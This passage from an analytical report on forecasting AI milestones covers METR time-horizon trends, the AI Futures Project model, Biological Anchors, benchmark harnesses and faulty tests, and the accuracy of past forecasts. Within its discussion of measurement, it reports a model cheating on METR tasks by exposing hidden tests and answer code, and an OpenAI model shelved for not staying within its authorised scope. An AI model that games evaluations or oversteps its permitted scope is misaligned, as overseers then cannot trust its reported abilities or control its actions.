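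The kind of work being measured matters even more. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer scores them all and none involves working with others, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Naam compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He estimates the 80% horizon for that work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

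A factor of 33 is five doublings, or between 15 and 34 months. But a forecaster who switches to real work should also reconsider the required level, because the present and required levels have to be on the same scale. Engineers divide a year-long project into shorter pieces, so a company might be able to replace them long before its AI could do a year of messy work unaided. Nobody has worked out what horizon on real work would be enough.

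Naam's finding about growth is harder to answer. He reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the gap between the real-work and benchmark horizons will widen, and no single adjustment to the starting point will correct the forecast date. The evidence is limited because it covers only a few months at one company and Naam had to adjust the figures.

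### Errors in the present horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of error in a measured horizon. This choice accounts for the usual factor-of-two error bars, because METR has few tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

The fitted curve adds a smaller error. It assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

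The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of 60%.

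Cutting the present horizon by these percentages delays the forecast date by only a few months. A 35% cut is 0.6 of a doubling, or two months at the 89-day rate, and a 60% cut delays it by four months. The larger problem is that such errors mostly inflate the newest models' horizons, which makes the trend look steeper than it is and leads the forecaster to use too short a doubling time.

A change of pace over a few months is especially hard to detect. After METR measured Opus 4.6, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A sceptical post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out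 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

### METR's doubling times

METR has published doubling times for three periods, each measured with an older and a newer set of tasks. The ranges in brackets are METR's error estimates, where it gave them.

| Models released | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
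| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the newer figure for the whole period combines old and new results.

The forecast date depends on which period the trend line covers, because growth seems to have sped up. A line through all the data averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones, while a line that starts in 2024 shows only the recent rate but uses fewer models. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one of a working year would take about 45 months if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 30 months if it doubles every 131 days, and 20 months if it doubles every 89 days.

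The choice of tasks affects both the estimated time horizons and how fast they appear to grow. Switching to a newer set of tasks lowered METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. Based on these two models alone, which were released 29 months apart, the doubling time falls from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so show a slightly different trend.

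To choose between the periods, a forecaster needs to explain the speed-up. One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Companies greatly increased the computing power they used for it from 2024. Once a company has raised reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 5% to 50%, a tenfold increase, the share can only double once more. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

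Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, made the same argument in December 2025 and expected growth to begin slowing at about that time. It did not slow over the next few months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland had cut his to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results up to that month gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

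The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. The trend since 2019 has lasted more than seven years, so by this rule it can support a 45-month forecast. The faster trend since 2024 has lasted less than three years, so it can support a 20-month forecast of a working-year horizon but not a forecast for the mid-2030s.

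### Growth that speeds up

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If instead the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months. The total stays below 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, however large n becomes.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 16 hours | Four months each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
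| 3 | 128 hours | 12 months | 11 months |
| 7 | one working year | 28 months | 21 months |
| 10 | about 8 working years | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | over 8,000 working years | 80 months | 35 months |

Forecasters call this *superexponential* growth. It barely changes the dates of nearby milestones, but it brings very distant ones within a few years. The dates also depend on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which nobody can measure well. If each is 5% shorter, seven doublings take 24 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 80 months. If each is 15% shorter, seven take 18 months, and any number takes less than 27.

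The AI Futures Project gives a theoretical reason to expect such growth. It thinks AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. If the horizon only doubled at a steady rate, it would always be finite, and people would still be better at some longer tasks. The horizon must therefore become infinite at some date. This is a good argument about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, and the group accepts that the change could instead come as a sudden jump. A company also doesn't need an infinite horizon to automate its coding, because its tasks are limited in length.

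AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and AI's help might only keep progress at its present rate.

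Past data favour steady doubling. METR fitted curves to data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. However, those data end before most of the recent fast growth, and it would be hard to detect in them if each doubling took slightly less time than the last.

The choice of growth curve can affect the forecast date more than anything else. In December 2025, replacing superexponential growth with steady doubling delayed Kokotajlo's modelled date for fully automated coding by five years. Most of that delay disappeared when he also assumed a doubling time of about four months. The forecast depends less on whether growth will speed up further when the current rate is already fast.

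### How good must an Automated Coder be?

The required level is harder to choose than a round figure like a working month makes it seem. The AI Futures Project wants to predict when the *Automated Coder* (AC) will arrive, which is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Nobody knows what benchmark result such a system would have.

The group's model projects *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, rather than extending the time horizon directly along the calendar. The projection depends on assumptions about chips, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. The forecaster also has to decide how much effective compute an AC needs, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to set that amount. The group runs the model many times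 with different assumptions to produce a range of dates.

In the time horizon method, the forecaster guesses what horizon an AC would have and uses the trend to find the matching effective compute. The group admits "huge weaknesses" in this method. It is unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree strongly about whether growth is superexponential.

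Kokotajlo's own guesses show how much the date depends on this judgement. By April 2026 he had lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removed 1.6 doublings (log2(3)), or about six months at his four-month doubling time, whatever the present horizon was. In December he had wondered whether an AC might need a horizon of only one month or as much as 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years even at four months each.

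**Coding uplift.** *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

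The group prefers this method because the level an AC needs is less uncertain. Its full model gives 32 rather than 20, which adds only three and a half months. The present level is much more uncertain, and the subtraction makes small differences matter.

| Estimate of present uplift | Source | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | The upper figure in a METR study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's judgement | 21 months |
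| 4 | A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 | 13 months |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. The doubling time also comes largely from these surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months if taken at face value. Kokotajlo lengthened it to allow for an unusually strong model and for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

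**Revenue.** *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an AC would have, finds the corresponding ECI score, and converts that score into effective compute. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on the company's profit margins and how much computing power it uses to serve customers. The group's median estimates of current revenue growth are fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 15 months.

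With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three use the same projection of effective compute, so an error there would move every date in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs, and admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

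The model can also be wrong in ways that its range of dates doesn't show. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt it in December 2025, the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than new evidence. The old version had a bug, and it assumed, without its makers noticing, that software research would not get harder.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's,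 had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate may be too high, but if it is roughly right, the model's range was probably too narrow.

The August forecasts were already wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both had the same public data, so most of the difference comes from their judgement about what the model might have missed and how it could fail.

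### What went wrong with Biological Anchors?

Biological Anchors was the best-known attempt to turn a trend into a date before time horizons existed. Ajeya Cotra published it in 2020, when no AI system could do enough useful work for anyone to extrapolate from its performance. She used the human brain to make five estimates, the "anchors", of how much compute it would take to train AI of human ability, and took a weighted average. She then projected when companies would have that much effective compute, and her median date was around 2050.

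In 1988, Hans Moravec used a simpler version of the idea, based on how many operations a brain performs each second. He predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was too early, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra's forecast now looks too late.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with data from Epoch AI and finds that several held up well. AI improved mainly because companies used far more compute, and it was useful to measure better methods as a multiplier on that compute. Cotra was also roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. She made a smaller mistake in leaving out the trend towards longer training runs.

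Her serious error concerned *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, or roughly tripled, each year. Methods take 26 years to become a thousand times as efficient at the rate she assumed, but just over six at the actual rate, so this assumption alone can account for a difference of 20 years.

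The effect on the final date depends on how quickly compute grows. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently, a trillionfold increase in effective compute takes 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 12 at the actual rate. If spending levels off, the gap widens from six years to decades, because most of the growth then has to come from better algorithms.

Cotra's main source was a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier.

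But the choice of study explains only part of the mistake. Cotra assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers could optimise directly for the study's narrow test, which nobody could yet do for human-level AI. At the study's rate of 68% a year, a thousandfold gain takes 13 years. Her adjustment added 13 of the 20 extra years in the thousandfold example, and the choice of study added the other seven. Her reasoning was sensible, but she had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

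Tom Davidson's later model shows the same sensitivity to its inputs. It uses similar estimates of the compute required but adds AI's contribution to AI research, and it originally gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating only its data on compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's date is about twenty years too late. That judgement is based on newer forecasts, because human-level AI has not arrived and the date cannot yet be checked against the outcome. Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress can be checked against existing data, and it was wrong by a large factor.

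### Limits on compute, power and money

Extending any of these trends also assumes that companies can keep increasing the inputs that drive it. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it grows about 600-fold in five years. Cheaper computing can supply some of that growth, but companies also have to buy far more chips and find the electricity to run them. The AI Futures Project expects limits on chip production, energy, investment or the supply of researchers to slow the growth at some point, and it models slower growth in compute and staff in later years.

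Money is the clearest limit on how long these trends can continue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had combined annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is most of the world economy. Either AI will be doing most of the world's paid work by then or revenue growth will have slowed sharply. Slower revenue growth would make it harder to pay for the next increase in compute.

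If compute growth fell from 3.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year while methods continued to become three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 10.8-fold. If the time horizon depends on effective compute, it would then double every 6.3 months instead of every four. If the slowdown began a year from now, three doublings would still take 12 months, but seven would take 37 months instead of 28. A slowdown in compute growth therefore affects distant milestones much more than near ones. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

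There was little sign of such a limit in late 2026. METR said in its Anthropic report that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to Infobae. METR added that its understanding had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in this conclusion.

People also disagree about what caused the recent acceleration. METR was sure that faster growth in compute had not caused it at Anthropic, and attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research, though with great uncertainty. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If the economists are right, progress should slow when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly, though AI could make up part of the shortfall by finding better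 methods if METR is right.

Companies and governments may also slow development deliberately. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone planning around its dates has to add their own estimate of the delay from pauses, regulation or safety checks.

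## How does anyone decide that a milestone has been reached?

When a forecast date arrives, people can agree on what an AI system did but disagree on whether it reached the milestone. They may have tested it under different conditions, scored it by different rules, or stopped trusting the test. They may also mean different things by the milestone's name, or have different dates in mind.

### Two scores on one day

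ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. Scores depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

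The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness sends the model each screen, passes back its move and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

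| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

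OpenAI had argued for the Adapter's two settings in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched to the settings it uses in ChatGPT, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a good argument, since people who play the games can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

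ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It has decided to publish both scores from now on.

OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The announcement gives only the 99.9% score and mentions the harness in a footnote. The results table lists that score beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated this comparison without a warning. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

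As of 3 September, a forecast that AI would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 had come true with one harness but not the other. The Adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, while the Standard score is a better guide to how it compares with rival models. A forecaster has to choose in advance which score will count.

### What to do about cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than it had for any public model tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

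METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If those attempts count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at METR's fastest published rate. A forecast that the leading horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) by July 2026 would have come true only if cheating counted as success.

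Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no results on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. For an employer who wants the work done as specified, 11.3 hours is the most useful figure because it treats cheating as failure. But that figure may change with the prompts and the wording of the instructions, which METR thinks also affect the amount of cheating.

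METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but a forecaster can't use this conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it.

The figures differ so much partly because METR had few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so changing the result on one of them moves the success rate for that group by 20 percentage points. Lee explains that METR can estimate an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest.

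METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on public models' abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the update. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

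The longer tasks should make it easier to find the limits of strong models, though their lengths are estimates. For the open-ended tasks, METR's employees decided which evaluations were useful, but another group of researchers might have set a lower bar.

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by asking how fast the horizon is growing rather than when it will pass a fixed number of hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis is a forum post with code written mostly by AI. It also could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and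 the doubling time might change if it had.

Changing the test tasks can also change whether the same model counts as having reached a fixed level. When METR introduced new tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from below three hours to above, so a forecast that GPT-5 would have a three-hour horizon was wrong in December and right in January. The same revision lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

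Growth rates in time horizons can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Faulty tests

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, and for a long time companies used it to advertise their coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

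OpenAI looked where errors were most likely, so that error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all the problems are faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores without making them better programmers. Faulty problems can delay a milestone and exposure in training can bring it forward, and nobody can tell from a score of 85% how much each contributed.

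FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, needed even more correction. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The hardest tier, which had 50 problems at its launch in 2025, now has 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and Sol 83.0%.

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2025 that AI would reach 90% on the hardest tier by the end of 2026. If more than a tenth of the original answers were wrong, no system could have reached 90% by doing the mathematics correctly. Astra easily passed 90% on the corrected problems. Most people would accept the corrected version, because the forecast was about AI's ability to do mathematics, but a forecaster can avoid the argument by stating beforehand that corrections count.

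### Claims of general intelligence

People can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform people on most tasks. A system that did most tasks better than people, but needed a thousand times as much practice to learn each one, would meet the second definition but not the first.

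Claims of AGI often start from an impressive score. When Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's benchmark, TNW's headline called the result OpenAI's "AGI number", although ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. ARC Prize praised Astra's results as a step change but declined to call the model AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

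ARC Prize did not change its criterion after seeing the result. It treats solving the games as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and Astra has not fully solved them on the Standard harness, the condition ARC Prize set.

Critics could still object that ARC Prize changes its benchmarks as AI improves, so there may always be another test for AI to fail. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved a game. With the Adapter, however, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. To its credit, ARC Prize published this result and called it a "material milestone". But it has not said which results would be enough to establish AGI, so nobody can use its benchmarks to settle a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year.

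Developers can choose definitions that are easier to meet, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its research-intern goal. Outsiders then have to decide whether to accept the company's definition as well as its evidence.

### Built, announced, released, used

Even when people agree on what the capability is, they can date its arrival to when a developer builds a system that has it, announces the system, releases it to customers, or sees it widely used. Months can separate these events, and some may never happen.

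OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Any capability that first appeared in this model therefore existed by September, when the public knew about the model but could not use it. By late November OpenAI had released a later model, Astra 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*). If Astra 6.2 can do everything the shelved model could, the public waited about two months or more for those capabilities.

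A company can also release a model while holding back some of its abilities. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI launched refuses to write even demonstration attacks. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations, and for customers on the Enterprise plan it stays off until an administrator enables it. Wide use of its other abilities will therefore come later than the launch.

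Outsiders often learn of a system long after its developer has built it. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. In September, every public source could therefore have been wrong about whether any AI had a particular skill.

The date that matters depends on the decision. A ministry preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks should care most about when somebody builds the capability, since thieves or rival states may obtain it before customers do. A college planning courses for office workers needs to know when employers will start using the software.

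### Whether the public evidence can support a date

These difficulties get worse when a forecaster combines many results into a trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He instead audited the evidence up to 12 August 2026. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections.

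He found three bottlenecks. One is that the records seldom cover the same systems. Predicting time horizons from training compute requires both figures for each system, but only seven of the 62 have both. Companies had kept the compute secret for most of the closed models, including every one in his sample from 2026. METR had not measured the time horizons of any of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

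Changes to benchmarks also make it harder to tell when a milestone has been reached. Costa compared seven systems on METR's older and newer tasks. A tenfold difference in time horizon on the older tasks corresponded to about a sixteenfold difference on the newer ones, so no single multiplier converts old results into new ones. But seven systems are too few to measure the relationship well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple conversion would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

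Finally, METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. That is two for each of the 26 systems with METR measurements, which suggests that Costa counted each system's 50% and 80% horizons separately. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results could be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters who reach similar dates from METR's chart are using the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

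The audit is a preprint by one author, who selected the systems partly because they had the records his original forecast needed. That forecast was to use METR's horizons, so METR was bound to supply a large share of his data, and the 73% does not measure its share of all AI testing. He also left out private data, so developers may be able to make forecasts that outsiders can't. His most useful finding is the shortage of systems with both a compute figure and a horizon, because anyone can check it by counting those systems.

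### Writing a question that can be settled

Costa recommends that a forecast specify its target, the version of any benchmark, and the exact model, tools, judge and computing budget. These details would have prevented most of the disputes over Astra and Sol. He also wants forecasters to disclose any gaps in their data and any sources that depend on one another, which helps readers judge the probability of the event but not whether it happened. To decide whether it happened, readers also need to know which date counts and what will happen if the test proves faulty.

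OpenAI's forecast of "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond" contains none of this. For materials science, one of the fields OpenAI had in mind, it could become this question: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will *Nature* or *Science* publish a research article about a new material that an AI system was the first to propose? The rules could be:

- Any AI system counts, released or not, with any tools and any amount of computing power.
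- Dated records published with the article must show that the system proposed the material's composition before any person did. People may choose the problem, and may make and test the material.
- The date that counts is when the article appears online, not when the experiment took place or a company announced it.
- Three materials scientists without financial ties to AI developers, named before the question opens, settle disputes by majority vote.
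- The answer becomes final on 31 December 2029, and an article that the journal has retracted by then does not count.
- If no article meets these conditions, the answer is no.

This precision has drawbacks. Journals can take months to publish, so a discovery made in late 2028 would probably miss the deadline. An editor's decision is also an imperfect measure of significance. A "no" would not prove OpenAI wrong, since its systems might have made discoveries in medicine instead. Testing the whole claim would take several such questions.

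It helps to test a draft rule on an awkward past case, such as the Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude produced together. If the rule had required AI to "make the discovery", judges could have argued for months about who deserved the credit. They could decide much faster who first wrote down a material's composition, if the laboratory kept records.

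## How accurate have forecasts of specific milestones been?

Since 2021, several groups have collected AI forecasts with fixed dates and tests, and many of those dates have now passed. The largest errors were in mathematics, where AI improved much faster than almost anyone predicted. Forecasters came closer on other tests. Some well-known predictions about driverless cars and radiology were years too early.

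### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at Berkeley, organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be each June from 2022 to 2025. At the time, the best score on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, was 6.9%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
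|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, at least two of the four forecasts would miss about 5% of the time. But better language models raise scores on both contest problems and exams, so the two misses are closer to one independent miss than to two.

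The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters were still wrong to give such a jump almost no chance. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 record was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group saw only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

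Forecasts of the MATH score for the following year were much closer. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, a little below his own median forecast. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 76.3%, and the result fell just below the middle half of its forecast (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*). But the Hypermind forecasters did badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, and the result was far above the range they considered plausible.

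Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data. He had expected only some of the improvements he listed to arrive, and most of them did.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. By the tournament's first review, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 concerned AI achievements, including a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

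| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The MATH score that AI reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score that AI reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one, but the four results are not independent evidence because the same advances in language models led to all of them. The experts were also wrong, though less so, giving Olympiad gold less than a one in ten chance.

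The superforecasters were wrong partly because they missed a piece of news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already scored 50.3%, but Steinhardt thinks they had not taken this result into account. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but he still judged the AI experts' forecasts to be better.

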